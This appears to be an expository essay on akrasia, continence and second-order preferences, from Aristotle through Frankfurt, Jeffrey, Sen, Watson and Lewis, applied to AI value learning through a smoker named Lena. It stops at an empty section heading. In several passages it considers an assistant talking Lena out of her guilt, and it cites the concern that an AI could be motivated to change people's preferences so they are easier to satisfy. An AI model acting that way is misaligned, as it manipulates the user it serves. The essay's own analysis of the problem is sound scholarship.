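# Akrasia, Continence and Second-Order Preferences in AI Value Learning

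## Akrasia, continence and an AI that serves preferences

Akrasia is acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what it would be better to do. Translators of Greek often render the word as "incontinence", and many philosophers call it weakness of will. Its counterpart, continence, is acting on one's better judgment despite an inclination to do otherwise. Philosophers have argued about akrasia since Plato, at first mostly about whether it can happen. It now matters in practice too, because some AI researchers propose building machines whose sole purpose is to learn what people prefer and help them get it, and an akratic person seems to prefer two incompatible things.

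Suppose Lena wants a cigarette this evening but judges that, all things considered, she should abstain. Her household AI assistant could hand her the lighter, help her quit, for instance by keeping her busy until the craving passes, or talk her out of her guilt so that she smokes and no longer minds. Each option would serve something Lena wants, so an assistant whose job is to do what she prefers needs some way to choose among them.

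### Aristotle's four conditions

The usual vocabulary for Lena's situation comes from Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Leaving aside the extremes of brutishness and godlike virtue, which he thinks rare, he distinguishes four conditions by how a person's inclination, judgment and action line up. If abstaining really is the right thing for Lena to do, they look like this:

| Condition | Inclination | Judgment | Action |
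| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue | abstain (no craving) | abstain | abstains |
| Continence | smoke | abstain | abstains |
| Akrasia | smoke | abstain | smokes |
| Vice | smoke | smoke | smokes |

Cummings (2022), in *Aristotle's Akratic*, has a similar chart about choosing grapefruit or cake for breakfast, but her columns record whether the person knows, desires and does *what is right*. Virtue gets three yeses and vice gets three noes. In the table above, virtue and vice look alike because the entries all agree in both cases. Only the added assumption that Lena ought to abstain distinguishes them, and a machine that has only Lena's inclinations and judgments to go on does not have that assumption.

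Virtuous Lena and continent Lena do the same thing this evening, but Aristotle ranks continence lower because he is grading states of character. The continent person has bad appetites that the temperate person (the one with the virtue that governs bodily pleasure) lacks. He would enjoy what reason forbids, but holds back from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, his only defect is that, more than most people, he has passions that conflict with his rational choice. Continence is impressive only where the appetite is strong and bad, since, as Aristotle remarks while setting out the difficulties of the subject, there is nothing great in resisting a weak appetite. A modern reader who wants to rank continent Lena higher because she had to try and virtuous Lena didn't is therefore praising a struggle that continent Lena faces only because she has bad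 appetites.

The vicious person has no inner struggle. Aristotle's main example is the self-indulgent man, who deliberately chooses to pursue the pleasure of the moment because he thinks he ought to. His judgment agrees with his appetite, so he has no reservations beforehand and is unlikely to repent afterwards. Aristotle compares the akratic to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its laws but has wicked ones. He thinks the akratic is better off because the akratic still grasps the right end.

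Aristotle thinks someone who indulges from conviction is harder to cure than the akratic, because people get their ultimate ends from character and habit, not from argument. He also considers the opposite view, which he illustrates with the proverb "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" On that view, the person who acts from conviction might seem easier to cure because he could change his mind, whereas the akratic already has the right opinion and acts badly anyway.

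If the assistant hands Lena the lighter, she remains akratic. Helping her quit makes her continent tonight, and perhaps virtuous in a year if the craving goes away. Talking her out of her guilt would end the conflict as completely as curing the craving, but by changing her judgment. If she was right that she should abstain, then in Aristotle's scheme the assistant has pushed her towards vice. But if she was wrong, say because she smokes one cigarette a year and her guilt comes from a severe upbringing, the same conversation seems kind.

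Aristotle saw that a person's judgment can be wrong. If continence meant standing by any opinion, it would sometimes be bad, and there would be a good kind of akrasia. His example is Neoptolemus in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, whom Odysseus persuades to lie, but who abandons the lie because telling it pains him. Aristotle answers that continence, strictly speaking, means abiding by the *true* opinion, and that the continent person abides by other opinions only incidentally. This keeps continence a good thing, but it also means nobody can identify a continent person without first knowing which opinion is true.

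A separate puzzle is how anyone can act against what they know is best. Socrates held that nobody does. Aristotle says that this contradicts the observed facts, but his own view ends up fairly close to it. On his account, the akratic has the relevant knowledge only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. He can say the right words, as a drunk can recite verses of Empedocles, but they don't affect what he does. This covers people who deliberate and then fail to act on their conclusion. Others, the impetuous, never deliberate and regret it later. Lena belongs to the first group, because she has thought about her cigarette and come to a view.

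The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that akrasia and continence are both chronic conditions. Cummings goes further and argues that akratic and continent people are the same kind of person and differ only in how often they slip, though she grants that this is hardly the standard view. Whether or not she reads Aristotle correctly, her argument is a useful warning to anyone who has to classify Lena by watching her, because one cigarette is consistent with Lena being either a chronic akratic or a continent person having a bad night.

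### Judgments and resolutions

Most recent work starts from a paper that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1970. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reproduces, has three conditions. A person acts akratically in doing *b* if and only if:

- she does *b* intentionally;
- she believes that some alternative action *a* is open to her;
- she judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better than *b*.

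For Lena, *b* is smoking and *a* is abstaining. If she lights up absent-mindedly, she isn't smoking intentionally. If she believes she is powerless to refrain, she sees no alternative. If she thinks only that abstaining would be *healthier*, and that smoking would be better overall, her choice is no more puzzling than picking chocolate mousse over dry cereal.

Unlike Aristotle's account of continence, the definition does not require the judgment to be correct. "Better judgment" here means a judgment about which option is better, which can be a poor one. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes a student, Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a chemistry PhD, though she has no great talent for chemistry and keeps discounting her restlessness and sadness. If she quits on impulse, she acts akratically, but on Arpaly's view she also acts rationally, because quitting fits the rest of what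 she believes and wants. Defenders of the traditional view reply that her reasoning is still defective because she ignored her own conclusion, though they can agree with Arpaly that the conclusion was mistaken.

Davidson was certain that akratic actions exist, but two attractive principles appear to rule them out. The first is that if a person wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes herself free to do either, then she will do *a* if she intentionally does either of them. The second is that a person who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*. If both are true, Lena's judgment determines what she wants more, which determines what she does, so she cannot freely smoke while judging that it would be better not to.

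Davidson's solution was to distinguish judging that abstaining is better, all things considered, from concluding outright that it is better. The first is only a judgment about what the considerations support. A detective can see that all his evidence points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it, and Lena can likewise stop short of the outright conclusion. She is irrational to stop there, but she does not contradict herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers think this account leaves out real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine even though he needs a clear head in the morning. Sam says without qualification that it would be best to abstain, but he keeps drinking.

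Someone who keeps both principles and rejects Davidson's distinction can infer people's judgments from their behaviour. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held a view of this kind. For Hare, if Lena smokes, either she was unable to refrain or she did not genuinely judge that she ought to refrain. An assistant built on Hare's theory would not need a separate record of Lena's judgment, since her free choices would already reveal it. The dispute over whether akrasia exists is therefore also about what we can infer from a person's choices.

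Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will. In his example, a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it is akratic. He is also weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps succumbing to rare steaks. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is inconsistent, perhaps culpably so, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. On this account, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. The revision must be unreasonable because sticking to a silly resolution at great cost is mere stubbornness.

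Either failure can also occur without the other in Lena's case. If she thinks she should quit but has never resolved to, smoking tonight is akratic but not weak-willed. Suppose instead that she resolved on Sunday to quit, but by Tuesday, because of her craving, she no longer thinks quitting matters. Smoking is then weak-willed, but it isn't akratic because it no longer goes against her judgment.

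The distinction has not held up so well as an account of what ordinary speakers mean by "weakness of will". Holton and May (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments and concluded that the everyday notion is a looser cluster that depends on several factors. The distinction can still separate two things that can go wrong, since that doesn't depend on ordinary usage.

Strength of will does not always help people do what they judge best, either. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that self-control is a general capacity for keeping behaviour in line with an intention, whether or not one judges the intended action best. In one case, borrowed from Alfred Mele, a youth called Bruce thinks he should not join his friends in a break-in, joins them anyway, and then needs self-control to keep from running away. If Koi is right, an assistant that simply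 strengthened Lena's willpower could help her carry out plans she thinks are bad.

### Preferences, and machines that learn them

Economists and AI researchers usually describe what someone wants with a preference ordering, which ranks the available options from best to worst and allows ties. The notation *a* ≻ *b* means that the person strictly prefers *a* to *b*, which rules out *b* ≻ *a*. In the standard theory the ordering is complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, then *a* ≻ *c*). We can then assign each option in a finite list a number *u* such that *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≻ *b*, and a machine can maximize *u*.

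A preference ranking can represent some of a smoker's trouble. Holton describes a smoker who prefers quitting for good soon to not quitting, but who, just before each cigarette, prefers smoking it to resisting it. These preferences don't contradict each other, because they concern different pairs of options and it seems possible to smoke this cigarette and still quit soon. A smoker who always acts on the strongest desire therefore never quits, even though their ranking is always consistent.

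Lena can smoke this evening or abstain. She is inclined to smoke (smoke ≻ abstain) but judges it better to abstain (abstain ≻ smoke), and no single ordering can contain both rankings. We can discard one ranking, keep both as separate orderings, or add a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have.

How much this matters depends on what the machine does with the ordering. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues against the usual way of building AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. People can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective will defend it against interference. His alternative relies on value learning: the machine infers what people want from evidence, instead of starting with a fixed objective. He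 restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Aristotelian critics of Russell have since disputed whether preferences are the right thing to serve.

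Russell makes the principles precise with assistance games. A human and a robot share a payoff, which in the basic version only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and updates it as it watches the human act. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour, except that the human knows about the robot and may try to teach it.

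Suppose, as a toy example, that the assistant starts with even odds between "Lena prefers smoking" and "Lena prefers abstaining", and assumes that each evening she independently has a nine in ten chance of choosing what she prefers. After she smokes one evening, the odds are nine to one that she prefers smoking, and after she smokes a second evening they are eighty-one to one. The calculation is correct, but each hypothesis contains only a single ranking, so neither can represent that Lena smokes *and* thinks she shouldn't. If she throws the packet away in the morning and asks the assistant to refuse her next time, this model can only shift the odds back towards abstaining.

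Russell cites extensions of the basic game to people who are imperfectly rational and people who do not know their own preferences. The open problems he lists include how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and how to make sure that an AI has no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The assistant's third option, talking Lena out of her guilt, is a small example of what that incentive favors. It might take one evening, while helping her quit could take months, and either would bring her inclination and her judgment into agreement.

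Can an AI that learns and serves preferences represent Lena's conflict without discarding one side? If it can, does that representation determine which side the AI should support?

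## 1971 to 1977: Preferences about preferences

Lena's two rankings contradict each other in a single ordering, but they can coexist at two levels. The idea of two levels comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an attempt to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds. Animals have desires, and some even seem to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought that only humans seem to want to have, or to be rid of, particular desires.

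### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Lena has at least two this evening, one to smoke and one to abstain. A desire in this sense can be weak, unconscious or at odds with her other desires. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for her effective desire, the one that moves her all the way to action or would move her if she acted. Her will can therefore differ from her intention. If Lena firmly intends to abstain but the desire to smoke proves stronger and she smokes, the desire to smoke was her will.

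A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. It need not concern how the person wants to act. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats narcotics addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. He wants to want the drug but not to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't take it if the craving came.

Frankfurt therefore singles out the second-order volition, the desire that a particular first-order desire be effective. Lena has one if she wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does tonight. She must then already have some desire to abstain, since she can't coherently want to be moved by a desire she lacks. The physician has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. For Frankfurt, second-order volitions are what make someone a person.

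He illustrates this with three narcotics addicts who have the same physiological condition and who will all inevitably take the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win.
- The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, and he may be clever about getting hold of the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, which includes very young children and all animals that have desires.
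- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

The unwilling addict makes one of his desires more truly his own by siding with it. He can then meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, even though the desire for the drug is one of his desires. The wanton cannot say this, because he does not care which of his desires he acts on.

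Frankfurt uses the same structure to define freedom of the will as the freedom to have the will one wants. Both the unwilling and the willing addict lack it, the latter because his craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. But Frankfurt holds that the willing addict still takes the drug freely, because he has made the desire his own. If Lena's assistant talked her out of her guilt, it would turn her from something like the unwilling addict into something like the willing one, without changing her craving.

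In theory, a person can form third-order desires about her second-order ones, and so on upwards. Frankfurt answers that someone who identifies decisively with a first-order desire has thereby decided that no further question remains. His critics soon asked why being of a higher order should give a desire any authority. A person's second-order desires can also conflict, and if the conflict stays unresolved, she may have no second-order volition at all.

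### Jeffrey's notation

Frankfurt wrote about desires and did not use preference orderings. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey connected the two three years later in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), which he revised for the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*.

In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions. "Lena smokes" is a proposition, and she can prefer its being true to its being false. But "Lena prefers smoking to abstaining" is a proposition too, so she can also have a preference about whether *that* is true. Jeffrey writes "pref" between two sentences to say that someone prefers the first to the second, and he lets these expressions nest. His smoker, with S for "he smokes", satisfies both of these:

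- S pref not-S
- (not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S)

He prefers smoking to not smoking, and he would prefer to have the opposite preference. With *s* for smoking and *a* for abstaining, Lena's case is:

- first order: *s* ≻ *a*
- second order: (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*)

The two lines are consistent, because the first compares two things Lena might do and the second compares two states of her preferences. They would contradict each other only if the second line stated *a* ≻ *s* on its own.

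A numerical example can show that the two lines are consistent. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. Suppose that Lena isn't quite certain of her own preference, and that she sees three possibilities for the evening (the numbers are invented):

| Possibility | Probability | Value to Lena |
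| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers smoking, smokes | 0.6 | 4 |
| Prefers smoking, abstains | 0.3 | 1 |
| Prefers abstaining, abstains | 0.1 | 10 |

Smoking has a desirability of 4 and abstaining has a desirability of (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.4 = 3.25, so the agent prefers smoking to abstaining, or *s* ≻ *a*. Preferring to smoke has a desirability of (0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 0.9 = 3 and preferring to abstain has a desirability of 10, so with the same probabilities and values the agent would rather prefer abstaining, or (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*).

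The example also shows that second-order preference and better judgment can differ. The Lena in this table would love to be free of her craving. But given that she has it, she values an evening of smoking at 4 and an evening of resisting at 1, so she may well think that she might as well smoke. She has the second-order preference that Jeffrey's notation assigns to the reluctant smoker, yet she may not be acting against her judgment. Representing the Lena who judges that she should abstain tonight requires a second-order preference that works like Frankfurt's volition, where she wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does this evening, whether or not she has the craving.

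A person can also act against their better judgment but in line with their second-order desire. In *For An Amoral, Dispositional Account of Weakness of Will*, Harwood describes Cecil, a devil worshipper who works out what morality requires, accepts that obeying it is more important overall, and then wholeheartedly does evil because he wants to be moved by evil desires. Cecil is akratic by Davidson's definition, but Harwood denies that he is weak-willed, because Harwood defines weakness of will as a disposition to fail to act in accordance with one's highest-order desire. One can doubt, as Hare would, that Cecil really accepts a conclusion that never affects his motives. But replacing "judges that she should abstain" with "prefers to prefer abstaining" assumes that the person's second-order preference matches her judgment, and that can be false.

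### Sen's rankings of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at a similar structure by criticizing his own field. Economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, views about what should be done and actual choices. Sen wrote in *Rational Fools* that someone who had no use for distinctions among these "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen was mainly interested in what he called commitment, which he contrasted with sympathy. If the sight of someone in pain makes me miserable and I help partly to feel better, I act from sympathy, and helping serves my own welfare. If I help because I think it would be wrong not to, although I expect to be worse off than if I had walked away, I act from commitment. Commitment separates what a person chooses from what is good for her, so one ordering can't describe both. *Rational Fools* argues for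 replacing simple rankings with a richer structure involving "metarankings", which are rankings of whole preference orderings. A person might put the ordering she considers most moral at the top, the one she actually acts on in the middle, and the one that reflects only her own interests at the bottom.

Sen had already applied the device to the prisoner's dilemma in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player acted *as if* she had more cooperative preferences, both would be better off even by their actual, selfish preferences. A moral code can therefore rank preference orderings by how good it would be for people to act on them, whichever ordering people actually have. Sen also mentioned more personal uses, such as describing a wish to enjoy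 smoking less.

For Lena, Sen's meta-ranking and Jeffrey's nested preference are equivalent. With two options and no ties, there are only two possible orderings, *s* ≻ *a* and *a* ≻ *s*, and she prefers having the second. The two approaches differ when there are more options. Three options have 6 possible strict orderings, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so no one has a view about all of them. An AI that used meta-rankings would have to work with a few comparisons that the person has thought about.

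### The four conditions at two levels

The notation can now replace the inclination and judgment columns used to describe Aristotle's four conditions. The first-order preference represents Lena's inclination and the second-order preference her judgment, assuming that her second-order preference and her judgment agree. The last column gives Frankfurt's effective desire.

| Condition | First-order preference | Second-order preference | Effective desire |
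| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue | *a* ≻ *s* | (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*) | to abstain |
| Continence | *s* ≻ *a* | (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*) | to abstain |
| Akrasia | *s* ≻ *a* | (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*) | to smoke |
| Vice | *s* ≻ *a* | (*s* ≻ *a*) ≻ (*a* ≻ *s*) | to smoke |

As before, the labels "virtue" and "vice" depend on the extra assumption that abstaining is right. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same entries as the vicious person, but Frankfurt doesn't call him vicious. He points out that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, or for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

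The wanton has no row because he prefers neither (*a* ≻ *s*) to (*s* ≻ *a*) nor the reverse. Frankfurt warns against calling him neutral, which would suggest that he finds both acceptable. Standard preference theory cannot represent the wanton, because it assumes that orderings are complete. An AI that assumed completeness at the second level would wrongly infer that toddlers have preferences about their own desires. Aristotle similarly said that animals cannot be akratic, because they have no general judgments to act against.

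The same three columns can also describe people whose second-order preference is the bad one. Harwood's example is Hans, a young man whom the Nazis have indoctrinated and ordered to kill a group of Jews. He believes that he should do it and has a second-order desire to do it, but out of sympathy he lets them escape. With the options exchanged, Hans has the same entries as the akratic. Harwood considers him weak-willed but finds nothing to criticize in what he did.

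### What separates the akratic from the continent

The continent and akratic rows have the same first-order and second-order preferences and differ only in the effective desire. An AI that knew both of Lena's preferences perfectly still could not predict whether she will smoke tonight, so the two-level model needs a third element.

Frankfurt's effective desire is one candidate. It separates the two rows, but after Lena has acted it is only a name for the desire she acted on. Before she acts, the AI can identify it only by knowing which desire would move her, which is what the AI was trying to predict.

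Motivational strength does more of the work. Suppose, as a toy model, that Lena's craving has strength *c* and her first-order desire to abstain has strength *d*, and that her second-order volition adds support of strength *v* to abstaining. Her inclination is to smoke whenever *c* is greater than *d*. She actually smokes only if *c* is greater than *d* + *v*. Three of the conditions are then three ranges of one quantity:

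- if *c* < *d*, she has no inclination to smoke overall and abstains without a fight, which is virtue or close to it (Aristotle's temperate person would have no bad appetite at all);
- if *d* < *c* < *d* + *v*, she is inclined to smoke but abstains, which is continence;
- if *c* > *d* + *v*, she smokes, which is akrasia.

In vice, *v* supports smoking instead. With *d* = 2 and *v* = 4, a craving of 5 on a quiet evening leaves Lena continent, and a craving of 8 after a few drinks makes her akratic, though neither of her preferences has changed. This fits Cummings's suggestion that akratic and continent people differ only in how often they slip. The assistant could keep her busy until the craving passes, which lowers *c* for an hour, cure the craving, which lowers *c* for good, or talk her out of her guilt, which removes *v* or reverses it.

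Harwood defines weakness of will in terms of the strength of desires. For him, a person's will is weak when the desires that compete with her second-order desire are stronger than she wants them to be. Someone can therefore abstain and still show weakness, if the struggle was far more agonizing than it would have been with desires of the strength she wants. By this standard some continent people are weak-willed, and Lena on her quiet evening, with a craving of 5 against a combined 6, might be one of them.

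Strength also matters to the difference between akrasia and compulsion, which the table doesn't show. The unwilling addict has the same entries as akratic Lena, but his craving is irresistible, whereas she could have abstained. The philosopher Robert Audi, whose account Harwood is revising, holds that giving in to an irresistible impulse is never weakness of will. Harwood thinks it sometimes is, though he grants that nobody can fairly criticize the person for it. Whichever way the term is used, it would help an assistant to distinguish the two cases, since encouragement might be enough for Lena but useless to the addict.

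Explaining actions by the strength of desires can be circular. If the strongest desire is by definition the one that wins, then "she smoked because her craving was stronger" explains nothing. Harwood replies that the concept of strength makes sense as long as desires can be ranked, and cites two psychological studies, via the philosopher Gerasimos Santas, as evidence that we can test claims about strength. But a ranking is not enough for an assistant, which needs to know roughly *how much* stronger Lena's craving is to decide whether an hour's distraction will get her through the evening.

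### What choices hide

Treating Lena's effective desire as her first-order preference, and skipping the inclination, would be convenient because anyone can see what she does. Economists have a well-developed version of this approach, the theory of revealed preference. Sen (1977) explains in *Rational Fools* that if someone chooses *x* and rejects *y*, the theorist declares that she has revealed a preference for *x* over *y* and assigns *x* the higher utility.

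Continent Lena has the packet on the table and badly wants a cigarette, but she doesn't take one. By the definition, she has revealed *a* ≻ *s*. Her second-order preference is still (*a* ≻ *s*) ≻ (*s* ≻ *a*), so her row is now the same as the virtuous person's. The rows no longer show the difference Aristotle used to rank the two, because that difference was entirely an appetite she did not act on.

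The revealed-preference reading solves the earlier problem, since continence (*a* ≻ *s*) and akrasia (*s* ≻ *a*) now differ at the first order, but it makes continence and virtue identical. To distinguish all four conditions, a model has to record the inclination, the second-order preference and the effective desire separately. If this evening's choice is the only evidence, the second-order preference can't be inferred either, and the model can only distinguish people who smoke from people who don't.

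Further choices can help a little. Continent Lena might buy nicotine patches to get rid of her craving, while virtuous Lena would have no use for them. But a theorist who has recorded *a* ≻ *s* every evening has to explain why Lena is paying for a preference that, by his definition, she already has. The natural explanation is that she has wanted to smoke all along, but his definition rules this out. He could suppose instead that she is insuring herself against a future change of taste, or that she is inconsistent.

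Sen objects that theories of this kind explain behavior by preferences and then define preferences by behavior. He concedes that the theories are not empty, because they require a person's choices to be consistent, and observation could show that the choices are not. In practice, consistency is hard to test because time passes between choices and it is difficult to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. If Lena abstains on Monday and smokes on Tuesday, a theorist can say that she now likes smoking better, when only her craving has changed, from 5 to 8.

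Sen thinks a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and that we can learn about preferences from sources other than choice. Lena can tell her assistant that she craves a cigarette and hopes not to have one. An assistant that ignores this and relies only on her record of abstaining will infer that leaving the packet on the table does no harm.

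## 1975 to 2018: Does the higher-order preference have the better claim?

Frankfurt's unwilling addict sides with one of his desires against another. If siding with a desire is just having a second-order volition in its favor, Lena seems to side with abstaining, since she prefers smoking but would rather prefer abstaining. That doesn't settle which preference her assistant should serve. "Higher" only describes what a preference is about, and a preference about preferences can be as shallow or foolish as any other, so anyone who thinks it should win has to say why. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which of a person's preferences should have authority when an AI can change them. Philosophers have argued about Frankfurt's version of that question since 1975.

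### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) saw no reason why a person couldn't be a wanton about her own second-order desires. Suppose Lena wants her desire to abstain to win, but also wants to be an easygoing person whose desire for a cigarette sometimes wins. She may not care which of these second-order desires prevails. If she doesn't, having them doesn't commit her to either side, and the same could happen at any higher level. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so Watson says that adding them to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders".

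The toy model of Lena's evening treats her volition as just another strength, *v*, competing with her craving, *c*, and gives *v* no more authority than *c*. If *v* is too small, the volition loses, and the model cannot express the idea that it should have won.

Watson looked for the missing authority in valuing, which he distinguished from desiring. To value something is to think it good or worth doing. He found the distinction in Plato and contrasted Plato's view with David Hume's. On Hume's view, a person's desires determine how much each outcome is worth to her, and reasoning only helps her work out how to get what she wants. On Plato's view, she can also reason about what the outcomes are worth, and concluding that something is good can itself move her to pursue it.

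Watson gives examples of people who want something they see no good in. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother assigns no value to drowning the child, not even a small value that her other concerns outweigh. More often, he thinks, people do value what they desire, but the strength of the desire is out of proportion to the value. Lena might see some value in the pleasure of a cigarette and still want it far more than she thinks it is worth.

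On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they produce judgments of the form "the thing for me to do, all things considered, is *a*". Watson calls these values her valuational system and calls whatever moves her to act her motivational system. In akrasia, the motivational system moves her to act against her judgment about what to do. Watson admits that his distinction doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion, since the two systems conflict in both cases.

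Watson can also explain why second-order preferences so often match judgments. If Lena has good reasons to abstain, those reasons also make her want her desire to abstain to be effective, so her second-order volition follows from her judgment. An observer who learns that she wants that desire to be effective therefore has fallible evidence about what she judges best. Frankfurt's physician wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't judge that it would be good to take it.

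An attitude isn't a value just because it conflicts with an appetite. Someone raised to think divorce is always wicked may still feel guilty about it after she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson counts such guilt among the desires, even though people express it in moral language. Talking Lena out of her guilt about smoking might leave her judgment unchanged if the guilt is only a residue of her upbringing, but it changes her judgment if the guilt expresses what she thinks on reflection. An assistant couldn't tell which it was doing just from the fact that she feels guilty.

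Watson argues that valuing has more authority than desiring because a person's values make up the standpoint from which she assesses everything else. She can reject one of her principles only by relying on others that she still accepts, and if she rejected all of them she would have no standpoint left. This seems right as an account of which side Lena is on, but it doesn't show that her side is correct. It also leaves some awkward cases. For example, a craving can change her judgment while it lasts, so that she sincerely thinks smoking is worthwhile at nine in the evening and at no other time. Watson's appeal to a cool moment handles that case, but someone has to decide which moments are cool.

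He also came to think that people can freely do things they don't value most. He later admitted, in a passage quoted in Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XII*, that someone may find an activity fun or thrilling without thinking it best. If Lena smokes for that reason, it seems wrong to say that her own will is obstructing her.

### How Frankfurt tried to stop the regress

Suppose that Lena's desire to abstain is more her own than her craving because she has a second-order volition in its favor. We then have to explain what makes that volition her own. If a third-order volition does, the same question applies to it. If the second-order volition needs no support, it is hard to see why the desire to abstain needed any. Holton imagines someone implanting a second-order desire in a person by hypnosis. Bringing her first-order desires into line with it wouldn't make her free, and a hypnotist could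 implant a third-order desire too.

Watson thought it arbitrary to stop the ascent with a "decisive" commitment, as Frankfurt's original paper did. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) reports that Frankfurt conceded in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". But Frankfurt denied in the 1987 paper that stopping had to be arbitrary, and he compared it to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the sum, then check the check, without end. But if two calculations agree and she has no reason to expect a third to differ, she can reasonably stop. In the same way, Lena can stop asking whether she endorses her volition once she finds no conflict and expects none, and by deciding she makes the desire fully her own.

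The comparison with checking a sum works best for doubt. A person checking a sum wants to know whether she has made a mistake, and repeated agreement is evidence that she hasn't. Lena may have no doubt about any of this and still want a cigarette. Holton points out that in cases of inner conflict, Frankfurt seems to need a decision to embrace one desire over another, and that Frankfurt doesn't explain such decisions in terms of desires. This may not be an objection to Frankfurt's view of freedom, but he would then have to give up the idea that we can identify which desire is Lena's own from the levels of her desires alone.

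In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt replaced the decision with satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a higher-order desire if she as a whole has no tendency to change it. This stops the regress, because the absence of a tendency is not a further desire that would need its own support. Peeters objects that satisfaction fits badly with Frankfurt's insistence that people actively form their wills. A person could be satisfied with a desire because she had reflected on it and found nothing wrong, or because she had never had the energy to question it.

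By the time of his 2004 Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt had moved closer to Watson on one point. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) writes that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to do anything. He still faces the question of whether to identify with the desire or dissociate himself from it. If he identifies with it, satisfying it gets some place in his priorities, perhaps a low one, but if he dissociates himself from it, it gets none. A father who suddenly feels a desire to kill his beloved son has no reason to do so, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. If Lena dissociates herself from her craving in this way, anyone adding up her reasons should leave the craving out instead of giving it a small weight.

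That makes a lot depend on which desires a person disowns, and people disown desires for bad reasons as well as good ones. The philosopher David Velleman, whom Peeters discusses, compares Frankfurt's proposal to the behavior of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks this effort to expel the hatred made him ill, and that he needed to let the two emotions mix. A craving that Lena has disowned is still hers, and she might learn something from it, for instance that she is miserable at work.

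### Lewis: valuing as desiring to desire

Watson had argued that valuing is a different kind of state from desiring. David Lewis accepted that people can desire what they don't value, but denied that we need a separate kind of state to explain this. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that to value something just is to desire to desire it. Holton notes that if Lewis is right, Watson's account and Frankfurt's converge. Lena's desire to want to abstain would then be her valuing of abstinence, so it would have whatever authority her values have.

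The proposal also gives the regress a natural stopping place. If valuing is desiring to desire, then a third-order desire is a desire to *value* something. Someone who wishes she cared about opera for its own sake, but doesn't, wants a value she lacks; she isn't valuing opera at a higher level. Lewis also distinguished what a person values from what is good. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining it as fully as we could.

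Holton reports a counterexample from Jeanette Kennett, who imagines wanting to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. It would be strange to conclude that such a person values strawberries. A defender of Lewis can reply that second-order desires don't count when a person has them only because the first-order desire would be convenient. That restriction would also exclude the physician and the Lena in Jeffrey's numerical example, who wants to be rid of her craving only because evenings with it are unpleasant.

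But the restriction has to pick out the desires that reflect how good Lena thinks abstaining is, and it is hard to identify them without mentioning her judgment. If we count her second-order desire only when it comes from her judgment, then its authority comes from that judgment too, as Watson said.

### Second-order preferences as a measure of welfare

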